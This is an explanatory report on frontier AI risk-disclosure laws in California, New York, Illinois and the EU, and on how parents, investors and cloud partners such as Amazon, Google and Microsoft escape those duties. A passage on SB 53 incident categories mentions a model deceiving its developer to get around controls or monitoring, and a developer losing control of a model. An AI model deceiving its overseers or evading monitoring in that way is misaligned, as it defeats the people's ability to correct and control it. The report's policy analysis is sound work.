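# Risk disclosure by frontier AI developers, their corporate groups and their cloud and compute partners

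## What is group-wide risk disclosure, and who is in the group?

Group-wide risk disclosure is regular reporting on a company's risks that also covers its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies. Some versions also include outside firms the company could not operate without. Insurance groups and bank holding companies in the United States already report this way, but developers of the most advanced AI models do not. The laws that now require these developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents place those duties on the company that trains the model.

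That company may not make all the decisions that the model's safety depends on. A parent company sets its budget, a cloud firm owns the machines, an investor may withhold the next instalment of funding until the developer meets certain conditions, and when the model goes on sale can depend on a distribution contract. People at each of these firms know things that the developer's staff don't know or have no duty to record. The dispute over group-wide disclosure is about whether the law should require disclosure from these firms as well.

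### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, an AI model above a compute threshold set by law (10^26 operations in California). It is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the preceding year. Counting affiliates' revenue to measure a developer's size does not settle whether the affiliates must report anything themselves.

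*Control* means the power to direct another company's management or policies. It usually comes from owning shares, but it can also come from a contract. Insurance, banking and securities law each apply their own test for it. An *affiliate* of a developer is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A company and all its affiliates make up a *corporate group*. A *partner* is a firm that the developer depends on but that is outside its group, such as a cloud host, a chip supplier or a minority investor. The distinction between affiliate and partner matters a great deal, and several of the industry's most important relationships are close to the line.

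Frontier AI statutes and securities law use different standards for how serious a risk is, and a risk can meet one without meeting the other. The AI statutes use *catastrophic risk* for severe harm, which in California means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from listed causes. In securities law, information is *material* if it is important to a reasonable investor's decision. Losing a large customer is material, though it endangers nobody. A small chance that a model helps someone build a weapon is a catastrophic risk even if no analyst would change an earnings forecast because of it.

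### Who reads a risk report

A risk report is a company's periodic written account of its risks and what it does about them, and its contents depend on who will read it. Public disclosure lets journalists, customers and other laboratories compare a company's claims with what they see themselves. It also reaches people looking for weaknesses to exploit, so companies leave a good deal out. Supervisory disclosure goes to a regulator in confidence and can include details of unfixed flaws. Securities law entitles investors to material information, whether or not it concerns safety.

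*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early scheme for deciding who should receive which information. Only government would see descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, because these are commercially sensitive. Safety test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own. A government body would have to be able to keep the information secret, understand it and act on it impartially. Under this scheme, developers submit the reports, and their documentation lists firms that fund or host the computing as "compute sponsors". Those firms do not submit reports themselves.

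### Who owns, funds and hosts the developers

The best-known American frontier developers sit in quite different structures.

| Developer | Who stands above it | Main partners outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, which also owns Google's cloud business and designs its own AI chips | Chip manufacturers |
| Meta | Nobody: developer and top company are the same | Chip and data-centre suppliers |
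| xAI | SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company | Chip suppliers |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, over a public benefit corporation | Microsoft as shareholder and host; other hosts; chip suppliers |
| Anthropic | A trust and a company of the co-founders; no corporate parent | Amazon and Google as investors and hosts; Microsoft; Nvidia |

A disclosure duty limited to the corporate group would cover very different organisations for each developer. For xAI, it would cover a parent whose main business is rockets and satellites, and for Google DeepMind, the owner of the data centres. For OpenAI, it would cover the foundation but not Microsoft. For Anthropic, it would cover hardly anyone beyond Anthropic itself.

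Anthropic has had to disclose more of its arrangements than its competitors because it listed its shares, which began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the directors, four of seven according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, cast 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

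It is not obvious whether the trust or the founders control Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, concluded that the founders will largely run the company and can, together with the employees, overrule the trust, which takes over only once enough founders have left. A test based on the power to appoint most of the board would identify the trust as the controller, while one based on general votes would identify the founders.

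Neither test would point to Amazon or Google. Amazon was to hold 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, citing an amended filing. Anthropic then enlarged the offer from 825 million to about 980 million shares, so the final figures should be slightly lower. All of this stock is non-voting. Amazon also owns notes that it could exchange for shares. Exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.8 percent, but an ownership cap that Amazon chose not to waive prevents this. Google's stake is capped by contract at 15 percent, according to court documents reported by Fortune (2026).

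Anthropic's commercial ties to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much larger than their shareholdings in it suggest. Anthropic must pay Google at least 114.5 billion dollars for computing by the end of 2033. It also owes Amazon 110 billion by the end of 2036, and Microsoft 44.9 billion, and it must pay all three sums whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales through the three firms' cloud platforms made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments at about 895.4 billion dollars, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with 69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 33.24 billion.

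Microsoft had invested 13.75 billion dollars in OpenAI by late 2024, according to press figures that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collected. At that time it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had a right to a share of profits. OpenAI has since reorganised into the foundation and public benefit corporation shown above, with Microsoft as a shareholder, so some details in older descriptions of the relationship are out of date.

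Nvidia does not fit into a single column of the table. It sells chips to most of the developers listed there. In late 2025 it committed 10 billion dollars to Anthropic, and Microsoft committed 5 billion (Nolan, 2026). Both bought more Anthropic shares in a private placement at the listing. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download open models. The purchase would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which other companies release their models.

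### What the other firms know and can decide

Parent companies have the most obvious influence. They approve spending, appoint the leadership and, if they own data centres, divide computing capacity between the laboratory and paying customers. If a laboratory asked for twice as many safety testers as it got, its safety report could describe the tests that took place without mentioning the request. The refusal would be recorded in the parent's budget papers. Sister businesses learn what happens after release. Google's search business, for example, shows the public model output as "AI Overviews", and its staff may well hear complaints about that output before the researchers do.

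For partners, there is documentary evidence. In January 2024 the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to answer questions in writing. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (FTC, 2025), a report by the agency's staff, describes the contracts, using documents running to September 2024. The staff removed or disguised much of the confidential information, so many findings refer only to "at least one" unnamed partnership. The conclusions are the staff's own, and they made no finding of illegal conduct. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, agreed in part and dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

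The staff found several ways for a cloud firm to influence a developer without owning a majority of it. At least one contract let the cloud firm's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud firm advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person served on both companies' boards for more than three years. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. This matters for safety because a developer might want to try a powerful model on a few of its own customers first, and the contract could make that difficult. Readers of the developer's safety report would see the release date but could not tell that a contract had influenced it.

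Money gives partners further influence. The FTC staff noted that developers had agreed to spend much of their partners' investment on those partners' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". At that time, Anthropic's published commitment to Amazon was at least 4 billion dollars; it is now 110 billion. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments if it halted training for safety reasons. Some of the investment is also conditional. Nolan reported that 30 billion of the 40 billion dollars Google pledged in April 2026 depends on milestones, and Hindustan Times reported that up to 15 billion more from Amazon is subject to conditions. Knowing what those conditions reward would help in judging how free the developer is to slow down.

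The FTC staff described a steady flow of information from AI developers to their cloud partners. Cloud firms saw model specifications, development methods and the processes for testing and deploying models. One respondent called employees placed inside the other company "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. One cloud firm tracked weekly revenue trends, and one document described a partnership as a crystal ball for future infrastructure needs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2023 that his company could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". A firm in that position probably learns of a very large training run well before any public report mentions it.

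Chip suppliers see less of the models than cloud firms do, but more of the preparation for training. They can use orders and delivery dates to work out roughly who is preparing to train a large model. When chips are scarce, chip suppliers and cloud firms decide who waits. FTC staff reported that developers waited several months to rent AI chips from the major clouds in late 2023. Changing chip supplier is slow because software written for Nvidia's chips has to be rewritten to run on others. Changing cloud supplier can also be slow. OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud seems to have still been under way 17 months after the companies announced it.

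The FTC was studying competition, and it did not ask about dangerous capabilities, safety incidents or safety test results in any of the five specifications in its orders. The only hint that partners receive information about safety came when Microsoft gave up its observer seat and a company spokesperson mentioned regular meetings on, among other things, "safety and security". The contracts show that partners receive a great deal of technical and commercial information, but not how much of it would help a regulator to foresee a catastrophe.

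### The case for and the case against

One argument for extending disclosure to the group is that the parent's budget papers, the host's capacity plans and the investor's conditions may all bear on safety. If they do, a regulator who reads only the developer's account will misjudge the risk, even if that account is honest. Kolt and colleagues gave three purposes for reporting by developers: to spread knowledge of risks, to push companies towards safer practice, and to help policymakers anticipate what is coming. The second purpose may apply more strongly to a parent than to a developer. A parent's executives can currently set the budget and leave the developer to ask what safety spending achieves. They would have a reason to ask this themselves if they had to sign a statement about that spending.

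Supporters also worry that groups could avoid the duty to disclose. If it applies only to the company that trains the model, a group could train in one subsidiary, keep the finished model in a second and sell access through a third, and only the first would have anything to report. California adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, which stops a group from escaping the duty by keeping the developer's own revenue low, but does not prevent other forms of avoidance. The concern is about what groups could do, but the reorganisations of the past two years have had more obvious motives, above all the need for capital.

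Opponents answer that regulators would not necessarily learn more from more reports. After an incident on rented servers, the developer, the host and each large investor could file separate accounts, written on different days and with different access to the facts, and the regulator would have to reconcile them. It could also become less clear who is responsible. At present a regulator knows whom to hold to account for a false or missing report. If several firms sign, each may assume that another has done the checking, and a developer in trouble can point out that its host knew too.

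A duty to report would burden firms with many customers the most. According to a figure cited by FTC staff, Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models in its cloud catalogue by May 2024, and it cannot study each one the way its developer can. A passive shareholder may know only what it reads in the accounts, so the duty would require it to find out more.

That last effect also troubles developers because the cloud firms that host them are their rivals. Anthropic told prospective investors that its dependence on a few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest", and that such conflicts could harm its access to compute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). It also warned that the cloud firms have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". The FTC staff raised a similar concern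 that cloud firms might use what they learn to build competing products. A law that made Amazon or Google answerable for Anthropic's risks would give them a legal basis to demand even more information.

Several of these objections are weaker if each firm has to report only on its own decisions, such as the conditions it attached to an investment or the capacity it withdrew, and only the developer reports on the model's dangers. The objection about rivals would hardly apply, and firms would duplicate less of each other's reporting. But this narrower duty would also produce less information, because a host that noticed something alarming in a customer's training run would still not have to report it.

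## What must frontier developers report today, and how often?

Frontier developers in the United States must publish a report with each new model and notify a state agency of the most serious incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, a written plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. Developers that sell in the European Union produce similar documents, most of which go to a regulator. No law requires a developer to cover all its risks in a single annual report.

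California's rules have applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's rules begin on 1 January 2027, as do some of the duties in Illinois. Other Illinois duties begin a year later.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has two tiers. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists the required contents: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A company could fit all this on one page without mentioning any risks.

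Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments for the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. They may include this in the system card or model card, the technical document that most of them already publish with a new model.

The framework must cover ten topics. Several concern how the company defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it weighs both before releasing a model or using it widely in-house. Others include its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents and its internal governance. The developer must publish the framework and comply with it, but the state sets no minimum standard for any of the topics. A California State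 Assembly committee analysis described the bill as simply requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that never hires outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

A model counts as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, and giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A model that stays inside the company therefore never requires a public report. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. Under a literal reading, a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to send, although its framework must describe how it assesses these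 risks.

Incident reports go to the same office, within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four types of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
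- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The injury conditions exclude many incidents. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading, even though the thieves could misuse the model for years. Only the deception category gives early warning, because it requires no harm. A report can be very brief, since the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

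Developers can redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to show that version to anyone, and it does not give the Office of Emergency Services its own power to inspect a laboratory or demand the full assessment behind a quarterly summary.

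The law guards against dishonest reports mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports they make through it with officers and directors every quarter.

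Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is 1 million dollars per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no penalty under SB 53 for ignoring them. The maximum is tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about 5 million dollars an hour in the first nine months of 2026. Bad publicity, or the risk that a false safety statement will come up in another lawsuit, probably matters more to these companies than the fine.

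### New York and Illinois

New York first passed a tougher law than the one it will apply. The original RAISE Act required annual safety reviews and let the attorney general seek up to 10 million dollars for a first offence and 30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law, and cut the maximum penalties to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one.

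The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten topics, while California requires them to describe only how they approach each one. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must send their internal-use summaries quarterly unless the regulator agrees to another schedule.

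That regulator is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, for example by specifying what developers must provide after an incident or requiring them to send it their frameworks directly. California's agency has no comparable power under SB 53. New York's reporting rules could therefore become much stricter without another vote in the legislature.

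Illinois went further in July 2026 with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the first law in the country to require yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). The act otherwise requires nearly the same framework, model reports and internal-use summaries as California. It also has New York's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and the same $1 million and $3 million penalties.

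From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

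State officials in Illinois also receive the redacted copy, since the developer may make the permitted redactions even when they ask for access to the report. So the auditor will be the only outsider with a right to the complete record. This improves on California, where no outsider has that right, but it makes the company's choice of auditor very important.

The starting dates in Illinois are not entirely clear. The Act sets a 2028 start for the framework and the audit but gives no separate date for incident reports, model reports or internal-use summaries. Under its wording, these would start when the Act takes effect, on 1 January 2027. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only the state disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as effective in 2027. A cautious developer would assume that incident reporting starts on the 2027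 date, especially as New York's 72-hour rule starts the same day.

The three states also differ on how far federal reporting could replace their own. California and New York let their agencies accept an equivalent federal scheme for incident reports, though New York would still require copies. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole Act, but only if the federal rules included independent audits.

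### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and has no revenue test. Providers must evaluate and secure their models, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. These duties have applied since August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

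A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories give the AI Office their framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a model report describing their risk assessment and safeguards. They update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. A provider that does not sign must comply with the Act in another way.

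The Code sets incident deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A breach counts even if nobody is hurt, so signatories have to tell the EU about a theft of model weights that they could leave unreported in California. They also have to file follow-up reports until they resolve the incident.

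Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Europe relies mainly on disclosure to regulators, while California relies mainly on publication but also requires confidential reports about incidents and the internal use of models. A developer active in both places writes two sets of documents about largely the same tests, and neither regulator automatically sees what the other receives.

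### What "annual" means in these laws

| Rhythm | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Developer reviews its framework | Developer reviews its framework (ownership statement every two years) | Framework review and independent audit from 2028; ownership statement from 2027 | Developer assesses its framework |
| Every six months | None | None | None | Updated report on the most capable models |
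| Quarterly | Internal-use summary, or a schedule the developer sets | Internal-use summary, or a schedule the office agrees to | Internal-use summary, or a schedule the agency agrees to | None |
| Per model | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report, with machine-readable risk summaries for large developers | Report to the AI Office |
| Per incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

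Several items in the top row are easy to mistake for an annual risk report. In all three states, large developers must review their framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The framework describes procedures, so in the review the developer checks whether those procedures still suit the company. The developer has nothing new to publish unless the review leads to a material change, in which case it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

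The Illinois audit produces a yearly document on compliance, so an auditor could truthfully find that a company had fully followed its framework in a year when its models became far more dangerous. The audit also covers only the part of the Act on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so an auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

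Illinois requires ownership statements every year and New York every two years. These list names, addresses, contacts and certain shareholders, but contain no information about risk. State agencies will also issue annual reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but these combine anonymised incident information from all developers. The EU's yearly assessment covers whether a framework is adequate and whether the signatory is following it. The six-monthly model report is the legal duty closest to a regular account of risk, but it covers models one at a time.

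These reports can omit information needed to judge a company as a whole. Suppose a developer releases five models in a year and uses a sixth, more capable one internally. It will publish five reports and send the state perhaps four confidential summaries. None of these documents has to cover whether the safety team kept pace with the number of releases, how much of the company's research the internal model now does, or whether risks that are acceptable individually are unacceptable in combination.

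### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A voluntary policy fills some of this gap at one company, Anthropic. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, the company committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is supposed to explain how the capabilities of Anthropic's models, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place fit together, and to give an overall judgement of the risk. The policy calls for outside experts to review the reports in certain circumstances, with access to text that Anthropic removes from the public version.

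This exceeds anything a state requires in both frequency and scope. But the same revision weakened Anthropic's promises to pause development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praised the company's comparatively detailed framework and its commitment to third-party audits, but urged it to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments". Readers may now learn more about the risks Anthropic sees but have less assurance about what it will do when those risks become too high.

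Anthropic can also shorten its risk reports, delay them or stop publishing them. How far the law limits this, for Anthropic or any company that copies it, depends on which document contains the promise to report. A large developer that promises regular risk reports in the framework it publishes under SB 53 must deliver them or risk a penalty. If it makes the promise in a separate voluntary policy instead, California can penalise a misleading statement about risk but probably not a missing report. Companies therefore have some reason to keep their more ambitious promises out of the SB 53 framework.

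### A common standard for internal use

Outsiders know least about a model in the weeks before its release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities for cyberattack, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Because summaries are quarterly, a developer could begin using such a model just after sending one to the state and release it before sending the next.

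Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, proposed one standard for internal-use reports that would satisfy California, New York and the EU Code. Whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing why that use is safe. The report would describe the safeguards and the remaining risk, and could generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model.

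The guide combines three risk factors with two threat vectors (routes by which harm could arise), one of which is insider threats. Harm becomes possible when all three factors and at least one vector are present. The guide lists indicators to report for each combination, so readers can see which condition the developer claims to have removed. For example, a company might accept that one factor is present and base its case on evidence that another is absent. Most indicators could appear in a public summary, but those on insider threats would mainly go to regulators in confidence because they could help a disloyal employee.

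One report for three regimes would save work and make companies easier to compare. Its main weakness is that the developer decides when a new model is "substantially" more capable, which is hardest to judge when a model improves in many small steps. A quarterly deadline is crude, but it applies whether or not the company thinks anything important has happened. Requiring a report every quarter and also whenever a substantially more capable model appears would deal with both problems and add little work, because the same document could meet both requirements.

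### How informative are the reports?

Most of the systematic evidence on quality comes from three scoring exercises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data and computing to risk evaluations and a model's effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspected that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

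The fall in the average somewhat overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added new companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Scores for companies in both editions are more informative, though the new indicators affect them too. They show a very uneven decline, with Amazon losing 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Companies often published risk evaluations without enough detail on methods for others to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, even honestly reported results are hard to interpret, because a model can do well on a test if it has already seen the answers.

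Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher on the index than other companies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, because the difference came mostly from information such as usage policies, and companies inclined to openness may have been more willing to sign. The index also predates California's law taking effect, so it doesn't measure that law's results.

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of the frameworks that the new laws rely on, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation, finance and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does, which is harder to excuse on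 the grounds that the field is new.

The gap was largest in governance, where the median framework scored 20 percent and the combined best practices scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer. Every company scored under 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many did not commit to steps like pausing development and instead used wording such as "may consider."

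SaferAI set a demanding standard, and its staff had to use judgement in scoring. They also assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. The wording still matters legally, because California penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. A developer that has promised only to consider a pause does not break that promise by carrying on. Precise commitments therefore expose companies to more legal risk than vague ones. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clear justification. The duty to publish a justification for material changes should at least make such weakening visible.

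The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is more recent and relies more on opinion. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. They could weight the evidence as they chose. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better on sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for the other two.

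The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of its indicators measure political positions, such as endorsement of an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its overall grades therefore do not measure disclosure alone. Its findings on frameworks are more specific and agree with SaferAI's. Five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. So far, regulation seems to have lengthened the documents more than it has strengthened the commitments in them.

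### Putting the laws into practice

More than a year after SB 53 passed, California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident information by urgency. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) identified these basic choices in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They support the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies verify their claims. One of the writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the group has ties to both government and industry.

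Singer and colleagues consider verification the less developed half. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment and to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, at which point a developer's most consequential model might be one it never releases. At present, the state would learn about such a model mainly through the quarterly summaries.

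Outsiders will find it hard to judge the quality of those summaries because they are confidential. The annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 covers critical safety incidents, not internal-use assessments. The office would have no duty to tell anyone if every large developer sent it four thin summaries a year. Illinois's auditors may provide the first independent check on whether companies send the summaries at all, but their first reports are due in 2028 at the earliest.

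## Do these duties reach parents, affiliates and investors?

These duties mostly do not reach parents, affiliates or investors. Under all three state laws, the revenue of a developer's affiliates helps determine how heavy the developer's duties are, but only the developer has to carry them out. A large investor is at most named on an ownership statement. In the European Union, the duties apply to the company that puts the model on the market, which can be a parent company.

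Davis Wright Tremaine called the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and described the result as a de facto national standard. The laws' main definitions match almost word for word, so gaps in California's definitions usually appear in the other two.

### What affiliates count for

California's definition of an affiliate, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes control through intermediaries, so a parent's own parent is also an affiliate. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the 500 million dollar threshold for the law's higher tier, but the reporting rules place every duty on the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, says that this tier puts stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers. Lawmakers apparently included affiliates' revenue to judge what the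 developer could afford.

A parent also avoids SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which applies only to frontier developers. If a parent's chief executive told reporters that a subsidiary's model was harmless, knowing that tests suggested otherwise, the ban would not cover the parent, though securities law might. The whistleblower rules bind only developers too, so someone in the parent's finance department who saw the parent refuse a request for more safety staff would have to rely on general employment law.

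Parents and investors may still volunteer information. All three states must give any member of the public a way to report a critical safety incident, although officials need not review those reports. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company caused a disaster, so a developer could blame its parent for a harm that the parent had no duty to report.

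### Who controls, and who trains

None of the three laws defines "control". This hardly matters for a wholly owned subsidiary, but it leaves unclear whether a cloud firm controls a developer when it has a large minority stake, an observer on the board and a hosting contract that the developer cannot easily leave. Insurance and banking law set ownership percentages that help to settle such cases, but the AI laws do not.

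A parent could also be covered as a developer itself. California and New York define a developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power. A parent that orders the training run and carries it out in its own data centre arguably meets both conditions, while one that only approves a budget probably meets neither. The definitions do not limit a model to one developer. The Illinois General Assembly dropped the separate condition about computing power, which may make it slightly easier to include a parent there. It also used the present tense "trains", so a company that finished its only frontier model years ago might argue that it is no longer a frontier developer.

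New York and Illinois define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", while California's chapter does not define the word. Read broadly, the New York and Illinois definition could make a laboratory, its parent and its host a single developer if they planned and ran the training together. A court might hesitate to read a general phrase that broadly, especially because the same laws treat affiliates as separate persons.

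If the laboratory is a division of the parent rather than a separate company, as at Meta, the parent is the developer. A group could take its parent outside the state duties by moving its researchers from a division into a subsidiary, without changing who makes the decisions.

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If a subsidiary trains a model for its parent, the parent is the provider when it sells the model under its own brand, but has no provider's duties when the subsidiary sells it under the subsidiary's name. Outsiders can check a model's brand more easily than they can find out who ordered its training, but the group chooses the brand and can therefore choose which company has the duties.

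### Ownership statements

*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) contains New York's only routine question about who owns a developer. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone with a beneficial interest of 5 percent or more in the developer, and earlier holders from the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only holders of 50 percent or more. Illinois has the same two lists, but SB 53 does not require such a statement.

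A listed company's 50 percent list may well be empty. Anthropic is now listed and has no corporate parent, so its statement does not have to name Amazon or Google, which each hold around 14 percent of the company. If the rule had applied a year earlier, Anthropic would have had to name both.

A private laboratory with a publicly traded parent meets both descriptions, and the laws do not specify which list it should use. The 5 percent list would include a large minority investor, but the 50 percent list might include only the parent.

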